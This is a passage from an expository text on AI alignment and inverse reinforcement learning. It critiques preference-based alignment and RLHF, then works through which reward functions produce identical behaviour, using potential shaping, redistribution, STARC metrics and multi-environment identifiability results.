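Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply similar criticisms to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They call the dominant approach "preferentist". On this view, people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, being rational means doing so, and AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or of many people combined.

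There is some evidence that this approach is as common as they say. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, Smart and colleagues sampled only papers that cite at least one of four influential works, mostly about learning from human feedback, so their sample was likely to contain a lot of research on preferences.

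For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, preference is a *thin* concept, since it says that one option is better than another without saying how. Health, beauty and honesty are *thick* concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. They argue that people construct their preferences from thick concepts like these, and suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each value that bears on them.
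2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other in the light of the context, and ranks the options as far as she can.
3. Decide: she chooses an action that approximately satisfies the ranking.

The model gives a natural account of the polite guest. When there are two apples in the bowl, hunger gives him a reason to take one and manners give him no reason not to, so he takes one. When only one apple is left, hunger and manners conflict, and he puts manners first. If the host then says that the apple will go in the bin unless somebody eats it, taking it is no longer rude. Someone who knows the guest's values can predict that he will now eat the apple, but someone who knows only that he ranks "nothing" above "the last apple" would wrongly predict that he will leave it.

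Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that habits don't have to go through all three stages every time. They also doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to recover the values behind them. For instance, judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with everything already known in the field, and it would be hard to learn the concept of novelty just from seeing which papers a reviewer accepts. They suggest that language models could supply some of the missing knowledge, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words like "novel" and "helpful".

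### Choices without a complete ranking

The second stage can also fail to produce an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to judge either option better.

She can lack a preference between staying and moving without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra $100 for moving should settle the matter. Suppose it doesn't, even though she would rather move with the $100 than without it. Then no utility function describes her, because if staying and moving had equal utility, moving with $100 would be better than staying, and if they had unequal utility, she would already prefer one of them. She still has to live somewhere, and an economist who observes her choice will record it as a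 preference.

The usual argument for completing such a ranking is another money pump. She starts with the offer to move with $100. Since she doesn't prefer it to staying, she may swap it for staying. She doesn't prefer staying to moving without the $100 either, so she may swap again and end up with the same move but $100 less.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that someone with gaps in her preferences can escape the money pump by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the move with $100, she would refuse the move without it. The gaps then cost her nothing, but her choices depend on what she has already rejected. An observer who sees only the current options could easily mistake this for inconsistency.

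### Whether preferences should be the target

If preferences come from values, satisfying preferences may be the wrong aim for a machine meant to help people. People's preferences change with context and over time, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. Users of a chatbot may prefer flattery over the truth, or a quick answer over real understanding.

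*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want. The paper also argues that this standard couldn't distinguish such a system from one that respected people's agency.

These problems affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that this treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a superficial preference. Sen made the same complaint about economics.

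Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the usual description of RLHF is misleading. Developers typically ask people which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can judge that one answer follows an instruction better without wanting that answer herself. So the method already aligns models with standards for a particular job. They propose doing this openly, with everyone who has a stake in an AI system negotiating the standards for its role. A good assistant, for example, would help the woman in their example make an informed choice about where to live, without pretending to know where she should live.

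*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits.

One reply from researchers who want to keep preferences as the target is that these critics define preferences too narrowly. Russell says in *Human Compatible* that he means preferences to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. That would include commitments and ideals. This is a fair answer to the charge that preferences are selfish or superficial, but it has the same weakness as Hausman's. A ranking of entire futures is too detailed to recover from choices without knowing what the ranking is based on.

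Another option is to aim at *informed* preferences, which are what someone would want if she knew more and thought harder. This deals with users who like flattery only because they believe it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but say it doesn't help when a person's values change for reasons other than learning or reflection. For example, someone might take up an art form hoping to come to love it, and neither her earlier nor her later taste need be better informed.

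Defenders can also question whether someone who plans carefully would still behave as if her ranking had gaps. Suppose the woman decides to toss a coin between staying and moving. Before she goes, she will learn whether her job abroad is good (a 90% chance) or bad. If she tosses the coin regardless, she has a 45% chance of a good job abroad, a 5% chance of a bad one and a 50% chance of staying. She could instead plan to stay if the job is bad and move with a probability of 5/9 if it is good, which gives her a 50% chance of the good job and a 50% chance of staying. She prefers a good job abroad to a bad one, so this plan is better by her own standards. Anyone who follows it behaves just like a person with a complete ranking who is indifferent between staying and the good job and prefers both to the bad job.

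The argument assumes that the woman can assign probabilities to her own later decisions, which is disputable. Even if the argument succeeds, the observer would record an indifference that she doesn't feel. The argument supports treating complete rankings as summaries of how careful planners behave, but not as descriptions of their motives.

The most practical reply is that the alternative also depends on preferences, because people disagree about what a good assistant should do, and any negotiation over the standards has to consider what each of them wants. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. They object to using one for a general assistant that will be part of someone's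 life for years.

### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have found a different reason to separate choices from what matters to the agent. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson came to believe that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces "wanting", which makes a reward attractive and worth working for. They think "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, depends on other brain processes. Researchers in the 1980s had commonly thought that dopamine produced this pleasure. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because it doesn't require a conscious desire.

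In an experiment published in 1989, Kent Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in rats. The rats stopped eating and drinking and had to be fed by tube. The researchers then ran sweet and bitter solutions into the rats' mouths and filmed their reactions. Rats normally stick out their tongues rhythmically at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, as human babies do. The rats without dopamine reacted the same way. They no longer sought food, but they still seemed to enjoy sugar once it was in their mouths.

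The facial reactions of these rats suggest that sugar had value for them. This assumes that the reactions indicate pleasure, which rats can't confirm by telling us what they feel. An economist who offered them a choice between sugar and no sugar would have found that they didn't take the sugar, and might have concluded that it had no value for them. Facial reactions are behaviour too, but they aren't choices, so an observer who uses them has gone beyond revealed preference.

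Wanting can also increase without an increase in liking. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a signal with sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, into a part of the brain called the nucleus accumbens. The drug made the rats press the lever much more when the signal appeared, but it didn't increase their "liking" reactions to the taste of sugar. Robinson and Berridge have proposed a similar explanation of addiction, in which people want drugs more and more strongly even though they may enjoy them no more than before.

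Here, a motive is a state that causes choices, so "wanting" counts as a motive but "liking" doesn't. A reward function fitted to the lever presses could therefore capture part of what drove the rats. But someone who read it as a measure of pleasure would wrongly conclude that amphetamine had made the sugar taste better.

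## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour

Even if the rats' lever presses had depended only on "wanting", more than one reward function would have fitted them. Suppose an observer has a correct behavioural model, knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and has watched the agent long enough to know its policy exactly. She also knows the planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the agent's mistakes can't mislead her. Theorists have worked out exactly which reward functions she still can't tell apart.

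### Shifts and changes of scale

The bonus for days in B and the fine for days in A fit the traveller's log equally well because the first reward function is 1 higher than the second on every step, whatever he does.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. If a day in B is worth 2 to the traveller instead of 1, all his values double, but their order stays the same. Doubling the rewards would, however, change how a Boltzmann-rational traveller behaves. The difference in value between his two actions would grow from 1 to 2, so at a temperature of 1 he would take the better one 88% of the time, up from 73%.

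An observer who knows his temperature can therefore infer from his consistency how much he cares about B. Without it, she can't, because a reward of 2 at a temperature of 2 also gives 73%. A man who cares a lot but chooses erratically could leave the same record as one who cares a little and chooses steadily. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1, which measures the reward in units of the agent's own noise.

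In any smooth model of noisy choice, how consistently an agent chooses has to depend in some way on how strongly it wants things. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward but ignores its scale, it can't depend on the reward at all. Multiplying a reward by smaller and smaller positive numbers brings it towards zero everywhere. If scale makes no difference, behaviour stays the same as the reward shrinks, so by continuity it must match the behaviour of an agent with no preferences. This is true of every reward, so all rewards produce the same behaviour.

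### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999. They wanted to give learning machines extra rewards as hints without changing which behaviour was best. Their method, potential shaping, starts by assigning a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

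The additions cancel along any path. If the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). The same happens at each later step, and the one term left over at the end of the path shrinks towards zero. The total change is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts and not on anything it does.

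The same reasoning shows what happens to the action values:

1. Guess that the new value of each state is V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).
2. The new value of an action is then the expected value of R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)). The two γΦ(s′) terms cancel, which leaves Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
3. Every action in state s has lost the same amount, so the best one has too. This confirms the guess, because Bellman's equation has only one solution.

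For a maximum causal entropy policy, the ordinary maximum in the third step becomes the "soft" maximum, log Σ exp(Q). The argument still works because, as Kang notes, adding a number c to every action value adds exactly c to the soft maximum. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between action values.

Now give town A a potential of 0 and town B a potential of 20:

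| Step | Old reward | Shaping adds | New reward | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −2 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −20 | −20 | 9 | −11 |

Both actions in B have lost 20, and the better action in each town is still better by 1. An optimal traveller still goes to B and stays there, and a Boltzmann-rational one still takes the better action 73% of the time.

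Under the old reward, he seems to like being in B, whereas under the new one he seems to love arriving there, mildly dislike every day he spends there, and stay only because leaving would be so unpleasant. We couldn't tell which description is right by watching him travel between the two towns, however long we watched.

Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. A potential of 10 in both towns changes every reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which turns the bonus into the fine.

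Shaping can also swap means and ends. Suppose a woman can attend a one-day course or rest. Attending is unpleasant and has a reward of −3, but from the next day on she has a qualification worth 1 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later days are worth 9 today, so attending has a value of 6. Resting today and attending tomorrow has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she prefers to attend now. Now suppose shaping assigns a potential of 10 to the qualified state and 0 to the unqualified state. The reward for attending becomes −3 + 9 = 6, and the reward for each day with the qualification becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The two actions still have values of 6 and 5.4, but the reward function now describes a woman who enjoys the course and doesn't care about the qualification, rather than one who dislikes the course and wants the qualification.

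### One unknown for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for maximum entropy agents shaping accounts for all the ambiguity, as long as rewards depend only on the state and the action. Let π be a policy that gives every action some chance and σ the temperature. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce the policy and make those numbers the agent's true values:

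r(s, a) = σ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Because the observer can choose these values freely, the policy gives her no direct information about them. Cao and colleagues describe the fundamental challenge of IRL as having "to disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards", and the example of the woman on the course shows what happens when an observer can't separate the two.

Counting also explains the result. The traveller has four rewards, one for each action in each town. His policy has only two free probabilities, since his chance of staying in a town fixes his chance of leaving it. The two remaining unknowns are the potentials of the two towns. In general, n states with k actions each have n × k rewards and n × (k − 1) free probabilities, which leaves n unknowns. For the road network with 1,000 stretches and three turns at the end of each, the observer would have to determine 3,000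 rewards from 2,000 free probabilities.

Because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, economists usually assume a reward for one reference action in each state, often zero. This determines all the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest choosing this assumption with knowledge of the subject. For a shopper, it may be reasonable to assign zero reward to leaving without buying anything.

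The observer has no such obvious choice for the traveller. If she sets the reward for staying to zero in both towns, she recovers a reward of 10 for moving to B and −10 for moving to A, so he appears to care only about journeys. If she sets the reward for moving to zero, she recovers about 0.53 for staying in B and −0.53 for staying in A, so he appears to care only about where he stays. Both reward functions fit his behaviour perfectly, so an economist who reported either as his motive would be reporting a result of her own assumption about which rewards are zero.

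### The policy's own logarithm

The simplest choice of v is zero in every state. The formula then reduces to r(s, a) = σ·log π(a|s), so the reward for each action is the temperature σ times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At a temperature of 1, a traveller who takes the better action 73% of the time gets a reward of −0.31 for it and −1.31 for the worse one.

This is not a degenerate planner of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The agent pursues its reward in the standard way, but the reward is only a record of its habits. (For a Boltzmann-rational agent, a small adjustment does the same job. In each state, subtract the logarithm for the most likely action from all the others, so that the most likely action gets a reward of zero.)

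Under the log-policy reward, the agent's expected future value is the same whichever action it takes. The traveller's rewards average about −0.58 a day, and the entropy term in his objective adds back the same amount, so every state has a value of zero. He would behave the same way if he cared only about today, so an observer cannot tell from his policy whether he plans ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

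The log-policy reward also shows that observing a single policy is a weak test of the behavioural model. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models, because the observer can always construct a reward that produces it. Afriat's test is more demanding, since a shopper's purchases can fail it.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that if an observer searches among rewards of the log-policy form, the standard maximum entropy method is equivalent to copying behaviour by fitting a policy directly to the data with maximum likelihood. This weakens Ng and Russell's case for recovering rewards instead of copying behaviour. The advantage of inverse reinforcement learning has to come from restrictions on the reward, such as the assumption that it is a weighted sum of a few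 features, and if those restrictions are wrong, the recovered motive is wrong too.

Still, the log-policy reward has a practical use. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to compare policies without knowing the reward. If the traveller starts in A, settling in B is worth 10 under the bonus and moving every day is worth 5.26. Under the log-policy reward, the values are −3.13 and −7.87. The difference is 4.74 in both cases, so an observer who knows only how often he takes each action can calculate how much worse off he would be, by his own standards, if he moved every day.

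### Optimal agents reveal less

The observer can use the noise in the traveller's choices to infer how much better one action is than another. If the traveller always chose optimally, his behaviour would show only which action is best in each town.

Skalse and Abate describe the full set of rewards that have the same optimal policies. To construct one, the observer chooses any value for each state. She then sets the reward for each optimal action so that taking it achieves exactly that value, and the reward for every other action so that taking it achieves less. If she chooses a value of 10 for both towns, the actions that lead to B must each have a reward of 1. The reward for staying in A or going back there can be any number below 1, such as 0.99 or minus a million.

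Reward functions in this set have the same best plan but can rank the other plans differently. Suppose one reward function is the original bonus for each day in B. A second also gives 1 for each step that ends in B, but gives 0.9 for staying in A and −100 for moving back to A. Under both, the best plan is to go to B and stay there. For a traveller who starts in A, the first function makes never moving worth 0 and moving every day worth 5.26, while the second makes never moving worth 9 and moving every day worth about −468. A helper who couldn't get him settled in B would need to know which of these two plans he preferred, and she couldn't learn that from watching him behave optimally.

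Even this result assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. Without that assumption, a traveller who doesn't care where he lives but happens always to choose B behaves exactly like one who prefers B, so the observer can't recover the full set of optimal policies.

### Outcomes that depend on luck

A different kind of ambiguity appears when an action can have more than one result. Suppose the bus from A to B breaks down one day in five and leaves the traveller in A. If his reward is 1 for reaching B and 0 for a breakdown, his expected reward for taking the bus is 0.8. If his reward is −0.5 for reaching B and 6 for a breakdown, his expected reward is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 6, which is also 0.8. He would therefore take the bus equally often whether he wanted to reach B or wanted the bus to break down.

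Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It covers any change to the rewards for an action's results that keeps the action's expected reward the same, including any change to the reward for a result that never happens. If taking the bus from A never leads to a third town, C, a reward of a million for ending up in C that way has no effect on behaviour.

Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this ambiguity, because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. This simplification is harmless if the observer wants to describe behaviour in one environment. But people usually act to bring about results, and an observer who leaves results out of the reward can't distinguish the man who wants to get to B from the man who enjoys breakdowns.

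A better model of the agent's noise wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. The action values depend only on expected rewards, so redistribution leaves them unchanged. As Skalse and Abate note, any behavioural model that calculates choices from the action values has the same ambiguity.

Their main results combine shaping and redistribution. They also ask whether behaviour determines how a reward function ranks all policies by expected discounted reward. Two reward functions produce the same ranking exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

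| Behavioural model | Reward functions that produce the same behaviour | Does behaviour determine the ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Optimal, with every best action taken sometimes | Those with the same best actions in every state | Only in special cases |

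The first two rows assume a fixed temperature. If the temperature is unknown, the reward's scale is unknown too, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The special cases in the third row include a problem with a single state and two actions, and an agent who finds every action equally good.

These theorems apply only to finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes, for example, a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend these identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for maximum entropy agents with a finite time horizon and bounded rewards. They also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error ignores changes in the reward that do not affect behaviour,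 so more demonstrations in the same environment reduce the error only in the part of the reward that affects behaviour there.

### Measuring the difference between two rewards

If many reward functions fit the same behaviour, comparing a recovered reward with the true one number by number can be very misleading. The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This distance is about 27 between the traveller's bonus and its shaped version, although the two produce identical behaviour. It is only 2 between a bonus for days in B and a bonus for days in A, although these describe men who want to be in different places.

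Researchers have therefore designed measures that ignore differences with no effect on behaviour. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC in 2021, which doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, which uses some information about them. Skalse and Abate propose a family called STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison"). One version works like this:

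1. Choose a reference policy, such as tossing a coin every day, and calculate its value in each state. From the expected reward for each action, subtract the value of the current state and add the discounted expected value of the next one. This removes any shaping or redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, to remove differences of scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards.

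With the bonus for days in B, tossing a coin has a value of 5 in both towns. With the shaped reward, it has a value of 5 in A and −15 in B. For both rewards, the first step gives 0.5 for actions that lead to B and −0.5 for actions that lead to A, so the distance between them is zero. A bonus for days in A gives the same numbers with the signs reversed, and its distance from the bonus for days in B is 1, the largest possible.

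If the STARC distance between two reward functions is small, an agent that pursues one is guaranteed to do nearly as well on the other, even in the worst case. If the distance is large, there are guaranteed to be cases where the agent does badly on the other. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with the STARC metrics to within constant factors. Gleave and colleagues proved only the first guarantee for EPIC, and Wulfe and colleagues proved neither for DARD.

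An engineer who wants to use a recovered reward needs a measure that does this. But the guarantees apply to a single environment, and a distance of zero means only that two rewards rank the policies available in that environment in the same order. The rewards of the woman who loves the course and the woman who wants the qualification are therefore at a distance of zero, though their motivations differ.

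### Whether the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity of the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models "unproblematic" if the behavioural model is right and the observer uses the recovered reward in the environment where she learned it. By their standard, an ambiguity is acceptable for a particular use if all the rewards that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. Finding the best policy for the traveller in his two towns meets this standard, since going to B is best under every candidate reward.

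How reassuring this is depends on the observer's purpose. An engineer who trains a robot to repeat a task in the same factory can accept the ambiguity, but the economists who wanted to know how Danes would respond to a lower car tax can't assume it is harmless.

Of the four senses of "capturing" motivation, the candidate rewards fully satisfy representation, because they are by definition the rewards that reproduce the behaviour. They satisfy prediction only where the environment and the discount factor stay the same, and there the observer doesn't need a reward to make predictions, because she already knows the policy.

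Cause is harder to judge, because the candidates arguably all describe one motive. Suppose an employer offers the traveller, who is in A, two contracts. The first pays him 1 for each day in B. The second pays 19 when he arrives, deducts 1 for each further day he stays and charges him 20 if he leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, settling in B is worth 10 under both, so he has no reason to prefer either. Perhaps liking B and liking arrival differ only in when the payments come. If a motive is only a ranking of whole courses of action, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models do recover it.

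But this reply doesn't work for the woman on the course. If she attends for the qualification, she would stop once someone gave it to her, but if she loves the course, she would be sorry to miss it. A motive, as defined at the start, would go on causing her choices in new circumstances. Her attendance alone doesn't reveal which of these motives she has, so in the third sense the ambiguity is a real loss of information.

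The observer can still learn something about endorsement. If the reward measures what is good for the traveller, she can tell that, starting in B, he is better off staying than moving every day, by 5.26 in units of his own noise. She can't tell whether his life is good or bad overall, just as nobody could tell whether the two holidaymakers' favourite trip was wonderful or only the least bad. She also can't compare life in the two towns. Under the bonus, waking up in A and waking up in B are equally good for him. Under the shaped reward, waking up in B is worse by 20, and if B had a potential of −20 it would be better by 20. An economist therefore couldn't tell from how often people took the bus whether those in B were better off than those in A.

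## Whether observing more environments settles the reward

The two reward functions that fitted the traveller's behaviour equally well imply different behaviour once he becomes more patient. Suppose his discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99. If he gets 1 for each day that ends in B, he still goes to B and stays there. Under the shaped reward (19 for arriving in B, −1 for each further day there and −20 for leaving), staying in B forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while leaving for good is worth −20, so he leaves. He then remains in A, because going back to B and staying would be worth 19 − 99 = −80.

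Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the agent's own discount factor, and this shaped reward uses 0.9. If his discount factor is 0.99, the shaping subtracts an extra (0.99 − 0.9) × 20 = 1.8 for each day that ends in B, which turns the bonus of 1 into a penalty of 0.8. More generally, if B's potential is higher than A's by d, the bonus of 1 becomes 1 − 0.09d.

How often a Boltzmann-rational traveller chooses B reveals the size of this bonus. If he chooses B on 73% of days at both discount factors, the bonus is 1 both times, so d must be 0. This leaves only the original reward and versions of it that add the same amount to every step.

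An optimal traveller would reveal less, because under the shaped reward he changes his behaviour only when the bonus becomes negative, which happens above a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.94 he would still go to B and stay.

Someone's patience is hard to change in practice. The observer could look for two people with the same tastes but different discount factors, but she would also need to know those factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

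### An experimenter who controls the world

It is often easier to change what an agent's actions lead to than to change how patient the agent is. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, for example. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each.

They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. No experiment can remove *representational* ambiguity, which covers the scale and zero point of an optimal agent's rewards and the possibility that the rewards are zero everywhere. *Experimental* ambiguity covers all other cases, in which two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

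Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it arrives in. If the observer can set any transition probabilities she likes, she can then remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision:

1. Pair off the states, and let the agent choose within each pair which state to remain in. Pair off the winners, and repeat until one best state is left. Find the worst state in a similar way.
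2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state forever with probability α and to the best state forever otherwise.
3. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, halving the range of possible values each time. The agent is indifferent at the α that gives the state's position between worst and best.

This is the same lottery used to determine the utility of Bangkok, but offered in every state at once. With 1,024 states, the observer needs 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to estimate the rewards of all the others to within 1%.

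No experimenter has this much control over the life of a person or a mouse, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y on the way. The experimenter can place the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, she learns that y is rewarding and something about how its value compares with x's.

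In their simulations, one square of a 100-square maze had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They prove that an experimenter who always picks the maze that should rule out the most candidate rewards needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

### When two environments are enough

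Cao and colleagues consider two maximum entropy agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing".

The condition concerns changes to the reward that the observer can't detect. In the first environment, she can't detect a change of the form w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)], where w assigns any number to each state. In the second, she can't detect changes of the same form calculated with that environment's discount factor and transition probabilities. The pair is value-distinguishing if only constant changes are undetectable in both environments.

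With n states and k actions, the observer has n × k equations and 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state in the two environments. The town with 1,000 stretches of road and three turns at the end of each gives 3,000 equations and 2,000 unknowns. The spare equations also let her test her assumptions. Some reward always fits a single softmax policy, but there may be no reward that fits both policies. In that case, either the agents want different things or her model of how they choose is wrong.

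Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. They put the equations in a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of linearly independent equations. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. All 100 randomly generated examples they tried, each with 18 states and five actions, passed the test.

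They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which chance overrode the agent's chosen move either 20% or 40% of the time. They could recover the reward up to a constant by observing the agent under both conditions, or under one condition with two discount factors. If only the discount factor changes, the actions must differ enough in where they lead. The traveller's two towns meet this requirement because he can always choose either one.

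Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Suppose the observer knows the traveller's bonus exactly at a discount factor of 0.9 but misestimates it by 0.05 at a second factor. Her estimate of d is then wrong by about 0.6 if the second factor is 0.99, and by 5 if it is 0.91. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the policies can have large effects when the equations are nearly redundant. In 2024 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour argued that an observer who has only demonstrations needs to know how different the environments are, not just whether they pass a rank test.

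A deadline can help distinguish between possible rewards, as a second environment can. Suppose the traveller's rewards stop on a known date. With the original bonus, he heads for B on 73% of days up to the end. With the shaped reward, he does the same until the last day, when he almost always chooses B because the gap in value between his two actions is then 19 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues published a theorem of this kind in 2021 for environments without chance, in which the final state has no value. Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with chance and to final states of known value.

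The deadline theorems require a reward that doesn't change over time, and an environment in which the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. They also require the observer to know how much the agent values his final position. If the traveller goes on living in the town where he ends up, his choice on the last day also reflects how much he values living there.

### What has to stay the same

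All of these theorems assume that the reward stays fixed while the environment changes, but the reward can change even if the agent's tastes don't. When someone swaps the bus signs, the traveller still wants to be in B, but choosing "stay" in A used to earn him 0 and now earns him 1. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions, so in their terms his reward has changed.

An observer could attach rewards to results instead, but this brings back some of the ambiguity. The woman who attends the one-day course for the qualification gets −3 for the course, then 1 a day, and the one who simply enjoys attending gets 6. A third woman dislikes the course as much as the first, but gets 9 when she gains the qualification and nothing for having it afterwards. All three attend at a discount factor of 0.9.

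| What she wants | If the course stops giving qualifications | If her discount factor falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| To have the qualification | Rests | Rests |
| To attend the course | Attends | Attends |
| To gain the qualification | Rests | Attends |

Changing what the course leads to separates the second woman from the other two, but it can't separate the first from the third, because their rewards differ by potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, as Cao and colleagues note. Only a change in patience can separate these two women. At a discount factor of 0.7, the future days with the qualification are worth 2.33 to the first woman, which doesn't make up for the 3 she loses by attending.

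So observing an agent in environments with different transition probabilities settles the reward only if the observer has already ruled out rewards that depend on the next state. This is a serious restriction for anyone studying motives, because some people enjoy acquiring things more than owning them.

People's tastes may also change with their surroundings. A man who spends a year in B may come to like it, and an observer who compares his behaviour before and after the move would then be comparing two reward functions. If she doesn't know how rational he is, observing him in more environments doesn't help, because his behaviour across all of them is one larger policy, and for every reward function, some planner would produce that policy.

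### Circumstances the agent can't affect

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many environments we observe. Suppose the traveller gets a reward of 5 for every sunny day, whichever town he is in. Nothing he does affects the weather, so this reward never influences his choices, and nobody can learn from them that he likes sunshine.

Rolland and colleagues prove this for any *exogenous* variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The result holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment and affects the rest of the state. Such variables are common in economics, where customer demand and share prices, for example, are often treated as outside any one firm's control.

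The observer can still predict the traveller's choices in any environment where the weather is outside his control. But she cannot tell whether he would move to a sunnier region if he had the chance, or whether a cloudy year was bad for him.

### Assuming part of the reward

An observer with only one environment can remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward. For example, economists fix the reward of a reference action, or *anchor action*, in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The average can come from separate, direct measurements of reward, which is better than assuming it is zero for convenience.

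Another way to settle the reward is to assume that it depends only on the current state. Cao and colleagues show that some policies don't fit any such reward. If the traveller left A on 73% of days but stayed in B on 90%, no reward for starting a day in B could explain both percentages. His actual behaviour does fit a reward of 1.11 for each day he starts in B.

Each of these assumptions reproduces his behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, but they lead to different predictions elsewhere:

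| Assumption | Recovered reward | Share of days he heads for B at 0.99 | Best town if someone swaps the bus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns nothing | 10 for moving to B, −10 for moving to A | 52% | A |
| Moving earns nothing | 0.53 for staying in B, −0.53 for staying in A | 74% | A |
| Only the current town matters | 1.11 for each day that begins in B | 75% | B |

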